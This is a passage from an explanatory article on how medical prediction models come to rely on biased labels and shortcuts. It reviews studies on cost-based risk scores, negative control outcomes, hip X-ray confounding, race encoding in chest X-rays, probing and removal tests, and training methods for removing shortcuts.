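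The programme could also have distorted the comparison. Patients with high scores were more likely to get extra care, and if that care made them healthier, the score would seem to have overestimated their illness. Obermeyer and colleagues ruled out a large effect of this kind with several checks. Only 1.3% of the sample was enrolled, so the programme probably didn't change the averages much, except near the top of the scale.

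Even better measures of illness do not show how much each patient would gain from the programme, which is what a health system wants to know. The whole industry assumes that the sickest patients would gain the most, and the retrained models depend on that assumption as much as the original did. The assumption may fail for patients who are too ill for extra appointments to make a difference.

### More inputs can make a biased label worse

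A hospital that can't replace its label might give the model more inputs instead, which can backfire. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* gives the exact condition. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy on which the hospital trains its model, X the inputs the model already has and Z a new one. Adding Z changes each person's prediction by some amount D. The mean squared error on the true outcome then changes by

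E[D²] − 2 E[Cov(D, Y | X)]

where E[D²] is the average squared change in the predictions, and the covariance measures how well those changes follow the true outcome among people with the same X. If the label is the true outcome, the covariance term equals 2 E[D²], so the error falls by E[D²] and more information is better. If the covariance is zero or negative, the error is certain to rise. A small positive covariance does damage too, as long as it is less than half of E[D²].

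This implies that a single new input that enters the model linearly should be left out if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, it is unrelated to the true outcome or is related to the true outcome and the proxy in opposite directions. The paper's main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences there to be arrested that many times. If neighbourhood has little influence on behaviour, that person will probably commit fewer crimes in future too. But the police are more likely to arrest that person again, so a model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise the person's risk score when it should lower it.

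The researchers tested the idea on a synthetic version of the care-management data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one with 128 that left out past costs and demographic variables. They counted how many patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year each model would enrol. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients. Past costs predict future costs well, but using them also makes the score reflect past inequality in spending.

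So a hospital can reduce the harm of a bad label without replacing it, but it needs some knowledge of the true outcome. It can calculate from its own records how an input relates to the proxy, but usually not how the input relates to the true outcome. In the arrest example, the researchers had to simulate offences under a range of assumptions. They suggest measuring the true outcome as an extra target for a small group of people, too few to train a model on but perhaps enough to decide which inputs to keep.

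### Choosing a label from a thousand patients

A small sample may also help choose the label itself. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called AEquity for comparing several candidate outcomes before training a full model. The paper distinguishes bias that makes a model less accurate for one group from the kind the cost algorithm had, "performance-invariant bias", in which accuracy is equal but the people the model selects are not alike.

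AEquity uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. For each candidate label, the method takes the patients that label marks as high-risk and separates them by race. It trains the autoencoder on samples of increasing size from each group and plots the reconstruction error against the sample size. It then computes AEq, the base-2 logarithm of an estimated sample size, from the curvature of this plot. A higher AEq means the group's data are harder to learn. If the two groups have very different values, the label has probably picked out different kinds of patients in each group, so the method recommends the label with the smallest difference.

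Gulamali and colleagues tested this on the same three labels with a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black. The sample was about 3% of the available data. Among high-risk patients, the AEq values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47 when the label was total cost (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). Because AEq is logarithmic, this corresponds to a ratio of about 1.4 between the two sample sizes. Avoidable cost also produced a significant difference. Active chronic conditions did not (interval −0.04 to 0.16), so the method identified the same label that Obermeyer and colleagues had found to be the fairest. Among low-risk patients, all three labels produced significant differences, though chronic conditions again produced the smallest.

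This result is promising, though the answer to the problem was already known. But AEquity measures whether a label selects similar patients in both groups, not whether those patients are in need. A label unrelated to illness could therefore do well, and a correct label could do badly if a disease took more varied forms in one group than in the other. Another difficulty appears in the method's second use for label choice, on a national health survey, where the difference between Black and white participants was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five. AEquity therefore favoured the five-year label. Both labels count deaths correctly but over different periods, so a doctor who needs to know who will die within a year can't switch to the five-year label just because the groups look more alike on it.

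Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that when AEquity finds a distorted label, someone still has to supply a better one, which takes expert knowledge and can be expensive. They also note that AEquity cannot identify the cause of a difference if the data contain nothing about that cause. A hospital that had recorded only total cost and avoidable cost would have learned only that both were suspect.

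### Outcomes that should show no effect

Epidemiologists can test for confounding by adding an outcome that the supposed cause should not affect, and treating any apparent effect on it as a warning. A health system would need such a test to measure how much patients gain from a care-management programme, because it would have to compare people who joined with people who did not, and the two groups would differ in many other ways.

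Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) set out the method in *Negative Controls*, borrowing the idea from laboratory science. If a biologist repeats an experiment without the active ingredient and the reaction still happens, something else must be causing it. Similarly, a negative control outcome is one that the exposure cannot cause but the suspected confounder can. Developers of the intensive-care model TWICE applied the same idea to the exposure, using a drug that they expected to have no effect on the outcomes of interest.

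One example in *Negative Controls* concerns flu vaccination in older people. Several studies had found that vaccinated people were far less likely to die in winter, but healthier people might also be more likely to get vaccinated. The causal diagram has four arrows:

- general health → vaccination
- general health → death during the flu season
- general health → death before the flu season
- vaccination → death during the flu season (the effect in question)

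A flu vaccine can't prevent deaths before the flu season, because the virus is not yet circulating. If vaccinated people die less often in those months too, the difference has to come from general health or some other bias.

In *Evidence of Bias in Estimates of Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in Seniors*, Jackson and colleagues (2006) ran this test on 72,527 people aged 65 and over, whom they followed for eight years. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people, so a figure below 1 looks like protection.

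| Period | Relative risk of death | Relative risk of hospital admission for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During the flu season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After the flu season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Before flu season, when the vaccine had no flu deaths to prevent, vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death than unvaccinated people. During the season, their risk was only 44% lower. The bias revealed by the pre-season difference was large enough to account for the vaccine's whole apparent benefit. Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's records, the usual remedy, moved the relative risks further from 1, the value that indicates no effect.

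It is tempting to go on and subtract the bias. Suppose that vaccinated people are healthier by an amount δ, that health affects deaths during the season with strength a and deaths before it with strength b, and that the vaccine's real effect is τ. If the effects simply add up, the observed differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people are

during the season: τ + aδ
before the season: bδ

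A difference before the season shows that δ is not zero. Subtracting it from the other difference gives τ only if a and b are equal, and in these data they can't have been. The corresponding calculation for relative risks is 0.56 / 0.39 = 1.44, which would mean the vaccine increased deaths by 44%. More plausibly, the bias was fading. People close to death are unlikely to go out for a vaccination, so the unvaccinated group is frailest in the first weeks and becomes more like the vaccinated group as its frailest members die. The test established serious confounding but left the vaccine's true effect unknown.

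The method depends on the two outcomes having the same confounders. *Negative Controls* calls such outcomes U-comparable, where U stands for the unmeasured causes. If something affects vaccination and early deaths but not deaths during the season, the test will raise a false alarm. The test will miss anything that affects vaccination and deaths during the season but not early deaths.

A null result on a control outcome is weak evidence that the groups are comparable. In the equations, bδ is zero when the groups are equally healthy (δ = 0), but also when health has no effect on the control outcome (b = 0). Two confounders can also cancel each other out, and a rare outcome may provide too few cases to reveal a difference. In the flu data, the relative risk of a pneumonia admission after the season was 0.95, with a confidence interval that included 1. A researcher who looked only at that figure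 could have concluded that the groups were comparable, even though vaccinated people were still 26% less likely to die in the same months.

A prediction model needs this test only when someone treats a pattern in it as a cause, as a doctor might with asthma. A study of the care-management programme's benefits would need it too, but road accidents would be a poor control outcome. Extra diabetes appointments are unlikely to prevent accidents, as the method requires. But diabetes is also unlikely to cause many accidents, so equal accident rates between patients who joined and those who didn't would be almost no evidence about whether healthier patients were more likely to join.

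## What a model encodes and what it uses

Even when a hospital has recorded the right variable, predicting it accurately from a model's features shows only that the model encodes it. Testing whether the model's diagnoses depend on that variable requires a different method, and a study of hip X-rays shows how much the results of the two tests can differ.

### Hip X-rays and matched test sets

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They also recorded five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls) and 14 about how the hospital handled the scan, such as the department, the scanner and whether the order was a priority. They trained one model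 to predict fracture from the image and 19 more to predict the other variables.

All 20 models did better than chance. The fracture model had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.79 for priority orders, 0.98 for the scanner's manufacturer and 1.00 for the exact type of scanner. This step finds candidate shortcuts. A fracture model can exploit a variable only if it is detectable in the image and associated with fracture in the data. Of the 19 extra variables, 15 had a significant association with fracture.

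But these predictions could not show that the fracture model used any of the candidates. All 20 models were simple regressions on the same features, which came from a network trained on everyday photographs. The researchers left that network unchanged and compressed its 2,048 features into ten numbers per X-ray. A regression could therefore predict the type of scanner from features learned without any X-rays.

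To find out what the model used, Badgeley and colleagues kept it unchanged and varied which patients it was tested on. They built four test sets, each combining the 207 fracture X-rays in the test data with about as many without a fracture. In three sets, they chose the X-rays without a fracture to resemble the fracture cases in certain variables, so that those variables no longer helped to predict fracture.

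| Choice of X-rays without a fracture | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched for all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched for patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

On the last test set, the model did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). It had been predicting fractures mainly from the circumstances of the scan. A model given only the hospital variables reached 0.89 on the ordinary test data, and adding the image did not improve that score. Matching patients only for age and sex would not have revealed the problem.

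The matched sets control for the variables as a group, so they do not isolate the scanner's contribution. Matching for pain, falls and body mass index also happened to even out the fracture rates on the two most common scanners, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 cannot be attributed to those three variables alone. Matching can also lower the AUC of a good model. A network that detects thinning bones, for example, loses part of its advantage when the patients are all of similar age and weight. But this network did no better than chance, which would not happen if it could detect the fracture itself.

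Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an Australian model built by Gale and colleagues, whose AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. Fewer variables were available for this comparison, so the Australian model might still use an unrecorded cue. But that cue would have to predict fractures almost perfectly to explain an AUC of 0.99.

Differences between the two models could explain the results. Gale's team had about twice as many training images, 12% of which showed a fracture, whereas the New York model was trained on only 572 fracture images. Gale's team also trained a separate network to crop each image to the hip joint, which removes marks near the edge, and kept the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The New York team shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299, which may have erased fine fracture lines. They had kept their model simple so they could compare many models. Its failure shows what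 a network can use when the disease is hard to detect, but it isn't evidence of how most fracture detectors work.

A model that uses such variables can cause problems even when it is accurate. A radiologist who already knows the patient's age and symptoms will count them twice if the image score also depends on them. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if they were independent evidence. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the patient variables together.

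### The dispute over race in chest X-rays

Radiologists can't normally tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but neural networks can. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021; the 2022 journal version is cited as Gichoya and colleagues) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the networks distinguished Black patients from others with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, and of at least 0.96 on datasets from other hospitals. The AUC was 0.91 for hand X-rays and up to 0.84 for mammograms.

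The researchers found no simple explanation. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and the diseases in the patient's record with at most 0.61. They also froze a network trained to detect disease and fitted a new last layer to predict race, which reached an AUC of 0.86. They concluded that many medical imaging models probably contain information about race, and warned that if a model used it to misclassify Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images would not notice.

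*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that frozen disease models encode patients' age, race and sex from eye and skin images as well as chest X-rays, and links this encoding to unequal performance. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a probe predicted patients' demographics from 480 chest X-rays better than three experienced radiologists did.

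In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) objected that such probes cannot show that a disease model uses race. They fitted the same kind of probe to four networks, two of which had never been trained on a medical image. The table gives the AUC for identifying each group on one of their two datasets.

| What the network had learned before the probe | White | Asian | Black |
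|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe predicted race as well from a network trained on photographs of animals and furniture as it did from the disease detectors. Its success therefore doesn't show that the detectors learned anything about race from being trained to detect disease. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

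A network can fully encode race without using it to predict disease. Suppose that a network has two features, h₁ and h₂, that its disease score is h₁ + h₂, and that h₁ − h₂ is higher for Black patients than for White patients. A probe can then recover race from h₁ − h₂. Both predictions use both features, but either can change without the other. For example, raising h₁ and lowering h₂ by the same amount changes the apparent race but not the disease score.

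The experiment also supports part of the original warning. If even random weights preserve information about race, developers can't assume that a chest X-ray model lacks it. The two teams disagree about how worrying this information is without evidence that the diagnosis depends on it.

Glocker and colleagues looked for such evidence by resampling the test patients so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates. Before resampling, the model wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients with a finding as "no finding" in one dataset and 25% in the other, against a target of 20%. After resampling, the figures were 20% and 21%, so most of the disparity had come from the make-up of the test set. A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the first dataset after resampling, the model found 72% of the cases among Black patients and 78% among White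 patients.

Glocker and colleagues also trained a network with extra heads for race and sex. It detected disease about as well as the original, although its features revealed race far more clearly, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher than the probe had reached. They reason that if race helped with the diagnosis, the original network would have encoded it about as strongly. This result is evidence against heavy reliance on race, but a network could still make some use of a weak signal. They found no strong evidence that race explained the remaining gap, and they suggest that wrong labels, which resampling can't correct, may have contributed, for instance through past misdiagnosis of some groups.

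### Turning the encoding up and down

A researcher can use an extra head not only to measure what a network encodes but also to change it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) did this with age in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. Age is a hard case because many diseases are more common in older people, so a model that uses age isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers therefore count reliance on age as a shortcut only if it affects the model's fairness without considerably improving its performance.

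They began with a network that detects pleural effusion and gave it a second head for age. During training, they multiplied the age head's influence on the shared features by a number s:

update to shared features ∝ −(∇L_effusion + s ∇L_age)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Zero and positive values of s work like the weights in an ordinary joint loss. When s is negative, the age head still tries to predict age, but the shared features change in ways that make this harder. The test then has four steps:

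1. Train networks with 25 values of s and five random seeds for each, which gives 125 networks.
2. Freeze each network, fit a new probe for age, and record its average error in years.
3. Measure how strongly the network's error rates change with the patient's age.
4. Check whether the networks that encode more age are also the less fair ones.

For the third step, the researchers fitted one curve to the network's decisions for patients with effusion and another for patients without it. The unfairness score is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring whether they rise or fall. A score of 0 means no steady change with age, and a score of 0.01 means that performance changes by about 10.5% per decade, since e^(0.01 × 10) ≈ 1.105.

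To check that the test could detect a shortcut, Brown and colleagues created two altered training sets. In the biased set, patients with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than the others, up from about three years in the original data. In the balanced set, the two groups had similar ages. They applied the same method to race in a model that detects an enlarged heart, and to age in a model that recognizes acne in skin images.

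| Task and training data | How they measured encoding | Correlation with unfairness | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Error in predicting age | −0.224 | Yes |
| Effusion, biased data | Error in predicting age | −0.668 | Yes |
| Effusion, balanced data | Error in predicting age | 0.116 | No |
| Enlarged heart | AUC for predicting race | 0.469 | Yes |
| Acne | Error in predicting age | −0.177 | No |

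The negative correlation for age and the positive correlation for race both mean that more encoding goes with more unfairness. The signs differ because age encoding is measured by error, which falls as a network encodes more age, while race encoding is measured by AUC, which rises as a network encodes more race.

The amount of age encoding alone would have been a poor guide to unfairness. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose age probes had nearly the same error, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Average unfairness was 0.0016 (1.6% per decade) for networks trained on balanced data and 0.0384 (47% per decade) for those trained on biased data. The main score would have been no better as a guide, since the biased data raised the average AUC for effusion from 0.882 to 0.901.

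The model was much less likely to recognize acne in older patients, but changing how it encoded age had no significant effect on this unfairness. Acne had seemed the most likely place to find a shortcut, given this unfairness, the model's strong encoding of age, and an average age 18.6 years lower among patients with acne than among the others. Brown and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as acne looking different in older people or the training data containing too few older patients with acne.

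That conclusion is less secure than the table suggests. The correlation for acne (−0.177, p = 0.075) is close to the one for the original effusion data (−0.224, p = 0.016), so the results do not establish that only one model has a shortcut. The p-value also depends on how many networks the researchers train. With enough networks, even a tiny dependence on age would become statistically significant. The test also does not measure how much harm a shortcut does.

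In one model that separated normal from abnormal X-rays, the networks that encoded age more accurately were fairer, perhaps because the original network had made too little use of age. Removing the age information from that model would have made it less fair.

Reversing the age head's influence can also damage features unrelated to age. A network that got worse at everything may look fairer because its decisions vary less from patient to patient. Brown and colleagues guarded against this by excluding effusion networks with an AUC below 0.8. The same intervention produced no clear trend on the balanced data, which provides a further check. But the test applies to a family of networks trained the same way, so an auditor who has only the finished model can't run it.

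Achara and colleagues propose a test that needs only two networks besides the one being audited. One learns the disease from data balanced by sex, and the other learns to predict sex. For each of the three networks, a program ranks the regions of the image by their estimated importance. If the audited network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced network's ranking can explain, the audited network may be using a shortcut. The result can point to a suspicious region even when people see nothing unusual there. But two networks can rely on the same region for different reasons, so Achara and colleagues call the evidence correlational.

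### Controls for a probe

One weakness of probes is that a probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word's part of speech. For comparison, they randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech labels to each word in the vocabulary and trained probes to predict these labels. A probe can learn the random labels only by memorizing which word has which label.

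A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it did almost as well on labels with no linguistic meaning. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the second. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the second probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real labels.

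*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind the random-label control, which is that high accuracy on random labels comes from the probe. Its own probe, which works by prompting the language model, got 74.48% of the random labels right, even though other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. A random label depends only on the word, so features that identify the word already contain most of what the probe needs. High accuracy may therefore come from the features as well as from the probe. Glocker and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network avoids this problem because it changes only the features and keeps the probe and the question the same.

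A probe can also succeed by reading something that merely accompanies the variable, just as a perfect lesion detector would seem to recognize the scanner in a hospital where ill patients get portable scans. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work in which highly accurate probes exploited the format of the task. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes three claims that people often merge:

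- **Weak decodability:** a probe predicts the variable on data like those it was trained on.
- **Strong decodability:** the probe's prediction still follows the variable when a researcher changes the input, for example by moving a mug higher in the picture.
- **Steerability:** changing the signal inside the model changes its actions, so that the robot reaches for the mug as if it were higher.

Only steerability tests use.

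A conventional probe predicts a property from a model's features. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) does the reverse and tries to reconstruct the features from a list of known properties. In speech models, a conventional probe could identify the speaker from every version tested, but the speaker's identity explained only a modest part of the features, except in versions trained to recognize speakers. This method shows how prominent a property is among the features, but a network can use a faint feature and leave a prominent one unused.

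### Removing a variable from the features

A more direct test is to remove the variable from a trained model's features and see whether its output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's features, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. They then passed the altered features to BERT's unchanged output layer.

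Deleting anything from a network may damage it, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions as a comparison. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
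| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start of a phrase more accurately than the grammatical relation between words, yet deleting information about phrase starts did no harm to the model. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six properties are too few to show whether the two are related in general.

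The random deletions make some of these results less clear. Removing grammatical relations destroyed BERT's accuracy, but it also removed 738 of the 768 numbers that represent each word, and deleting as many random directions did almost as much damage. The evidence is clearer for parts of speech, where random deletions did far less damage. The result for phrases also depended on the task. In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where a phrase starts or ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 or 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than random deletions did.

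Many researchers use a quicker version and delete only the direction that a probe has found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose a network stores the same variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The network's accuracy collapses if the rest of the network reads the first copy, but doesn't change if it reads the second. In both cases the second copy remains, and a new probe would find it.

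Jiang tested small networks on simple tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. One network lost close to a third of its accuracy when Jiang deleted the probe's direction, but a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. Jiang also tested larger, pretrained models. Deleting the probe's direction lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.02%, but the model lost almost all its accuracy on the same task when Jiang removed every direction from which a linear probe could read the variable. Overall, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy after this fuller removal, but less than 3% after Jiang removed the same number of random directions.

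Jiang argues that neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether the network needs the variable. For an auditor looking for shortcuts, small drops are more dangerous because they may make a model look safe when it relies on another copy of the shortcut. A large drop that random deletions do not reproduce at least suggests that the network used something in that direction.

The probe may also find a direction that the network hardly uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to the formula for a linear probe. If the features are expressed as uncorrelated directions, the weight on a direction v is

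w = cov(v, f) / (σᵥ² + λ/n)

where f is the variable the probe predicts, σᵥ² is how much the features vary along v, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose that one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with f, while another barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01.

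Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people's birth years. The probe without a penalty predicted the years best, with a squared error of 0.067, against 0.251 for a probe with a penalty. They then copied the component along each probe's direction from one person's features into another's and measured how far the model's answer was from the first person's decade of birth. With the unpenalized probe's direction, the squared error was 13.7, the same as when nothing was copied. It was 7.1 with the penalized probe's direction and 6.4 with a direction trained specifically to change the answer.

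Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the unpenalized probe on the same prompts, so part of its success came from overfitting. But they found the same pattern in a small network where they could enumerate every input up to a fixed length, which eliminated sampling error. They recommend choosing the penalty based on how well interventions work rather than how well the probe predicts.

### Removal tests on medical images

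In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed each of 24 patient characteristics from the features of six pretrained image networks. They did this by subtracting the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from the characteristic. For sex, this roughly means making the average features of men and women equal. They then trained a new classifier for each of ten X-ray findings and recorded how far its AUC fell.

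Sex was the easiest characteristic to read, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001 on average. Removing race, which was readable with an AUC of 0.83, lowered it by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUC for the findings the most, by 0.018. The effect of removing a characteristic depended mainly on how strongly it was associated with the finding in the patients' records, which accounted for about half of the variation across all 1,440 combinations.

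A variable that a model uses is not necessarily a shortcut. Heart failure causes fluid to build up in the lungs, so it makes sense for a model that detects this fluid to use signs of heart failure. A removal test can show that the model depends on heart failure, but doctors have to judge whether that dependence is appropriate.

These small effects do not prove that the original classifiers ignored sex and race. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, and it could compensate by relying more on other signs of the disease. The linear subtraction also left much of the information about sex and race in place, since a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. When the researchers repeated the test on five characteristics with a nonlinear removal method, removing sex and race still had the smallest effects, though not zero.

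Removing race hardly changed the gap in accuracy between racial groups. The difference in AUC for the findings between the groups with the best and worst results went from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat widened it to 0.079. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups in how common the findings were and how they appeared in the images, along with imprecise estimates for the smaller groups. A hospital that found such a gap could not conclude from it that the model used race.

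Removal had a much larger effect where researchers already knew of a strong shortcut. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, studied skin images in which half of the benign growths but only 0.5% of the cancers appeared with a coloured bandage. They used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's features as many units. Only a few units are active at a time, so each tends to represent one recognizable thing. Using 25 labelled images from each combination of diagnosis and bandage, they switched off the 1% of units most correlated with bandages and left the classifier's final layer unchanged.

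Switching off the bandage units in one network raised its accuracy on cancers with a bandage from 33.5% to 74.9%, which suggests that the network had treated bandages as a sign that a growth was harmless. But on a similar task with pictures of birds, accuracy stayed high until the researchers switched off more than 70% of the units. Switching off randomly chosen units for comparison, as Elazar and colleagues did with directions, would show how much of the improvement was specific to the bandage units.

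## Training with labels for the suspected shortcut

Probes and removal tests examine a network after training. A developer who has recorded the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex or the type of scanner, can also use it as a label during training. The effect depends on how the label enters the training objective, and the most obvious way does little to keep the network from relying on the shortcut.

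### Rewarding or penalizing the extra prediction

Joint training, which rewards the network for predicting both the disease and the scanner, does not discourage the shortcut. It may even make information about the scanner easier for the disease head to use.

An adversarial penalty instead pushes the scanner out of the shared features, as Brown and colleagues did with age when they used a negative multiplier:

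L = L_disease − λ L_scanner

A third approach requires the features used for diagnosis to be independent of the scanner. The developer first uses a causal diagram to specify when that independence should hold.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several such methods on chest X-rays. The main target was fluid around the lungs, and 95% of the training images came from two of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis. Some networks were trained with a penalty on distance correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two sets of features are independent. Others were trained on resampled data, in which the rare combinations appeared more often. The researchers tested each network on ordinary images and on a set with the correlation between sex and diagnosis reversed. They also tried to predict the patient's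 sex from the features that the disease head used, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Training method | AUC, ordinary images | AUC, correlation reversed | Sex read from disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial penalty | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Resampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Resampling and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

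After joint training, the network did slightly worse than guessing on the reversed images. Every network in the comparison had a sex head, so the comparison doesn't show whether the head hurt performance, but the head clearly didn't prevent the failure.

Most of the improvement came from resampling. The resampled network is also another example of a network that encodes a variable without relying on it much. On handwritten digits, where the shortcut was line thickness, thickness was as easy to read from the digit features after resampling as before (84%, against 80% after joint training), yet the AUC on reversed images rose from 0.88 to 0.97.

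### A penalty that follows from a causal diagram

The distance-correlation penalty did almost nothing by itself. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, explain why such penalties can fail and what they need to work. Applied to the hypothetical hospital with portable and fixed scanners, their causal diagram has these links:

- disease → lesion
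- lesion → image
- scanner → image
- disease ↔ scanner (a correlation in which neither causes the other)

The lesion stands for everything in the image that depends on the disease. Makar and colleagues consider a family of hospitals that differ only in how often ill and healthy patients get each scanner. They want a predictor whose error is the same in all of these hospitals and as low as possible.

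They prove that the best predictor in one particular hospital meets this goal: a hospital that assigns scanners without regard to disease. There the scanner carries no information about the disease, so the best predictor uses only the lesion. Developers rarely have data from such a hospital, but they can imitate it by giving each patient the weight

u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v)

where y is the diagnosis and v the scanner. In the hypothetical hospital, 450 of the 1,000 patients are ill and have portable scans, so each of them gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45 = 0.56. Each of the 50 healthy patients with portable scans gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 5. All four combinations then count as 250 patients each. Under these weights, model A, which reads the lesion, is still 90% accurate, while model B, which reads the scanner, falls to 50%. An auditor can therefore use the same weights to test a finished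 model, much as Badgeley and colleagues used matched test sets.

The training objective combines the weights with a penalty:

Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + α MMD²

Here ℓ is the error on one patient and α sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much the distribution of weighted features differs between patients with portable scans and patients with fixed scans. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

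The weights alone would be enough with unlimited data, but with 1,000 patients they make training noisy, because the 100 patients in the rare combinations carry half the total weight. The weighted data are about as informative as 360 equally weighted patients. The penalty reduces this noise by ruling out many networks that use the scanner.

A penalty without weights would favour a less accurate model over model A. Model A does not use the scanner type, but in the raw data it still predicts illness far more often for patients with portable scans, and an unweighted penalty would count that difference against it.

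The guarantee depends on the diagram being right. Neither the disease nor the shortcut may cause the other, which excludes cases like heart failure causing fluid in the lungs. Every combination of disease and scanner must appear in the data, since weighting can't replace missing examples. The image must also contain enough information to separate the lesion from the scanner's effects. Most importantly, someone must first identify the shortcut and record it.

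Makar and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the main target and sex as the shortcut. They left out many women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the women in the training data had it and 90% of the men did not. In the second test set below, half of each sex had pneumonia.

| Training method | AUC, same correlation as in training | AUC, sex and pneumonia unrelated |
|---|---|---|
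| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

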